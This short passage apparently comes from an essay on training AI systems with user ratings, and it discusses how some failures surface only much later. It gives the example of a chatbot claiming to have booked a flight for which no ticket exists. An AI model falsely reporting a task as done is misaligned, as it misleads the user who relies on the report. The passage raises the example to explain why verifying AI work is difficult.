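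Verification also takes time, which can bring back the delay that frequent feedback was supposed to remove. *Learning through Discernment* points out that only later events reveal some failures, such as a cancelled booking. A traveller can rate a chatbot a minute after it claims to have booked a flight, but may not discover that there is no ticket until they reach the airport three weeks later. Developers can avoid that wait by checking the airline's records automatically. If someone asks whether to leave their job, it may be a year before they can give an informed rating, and developers have no records to check in the meantime.
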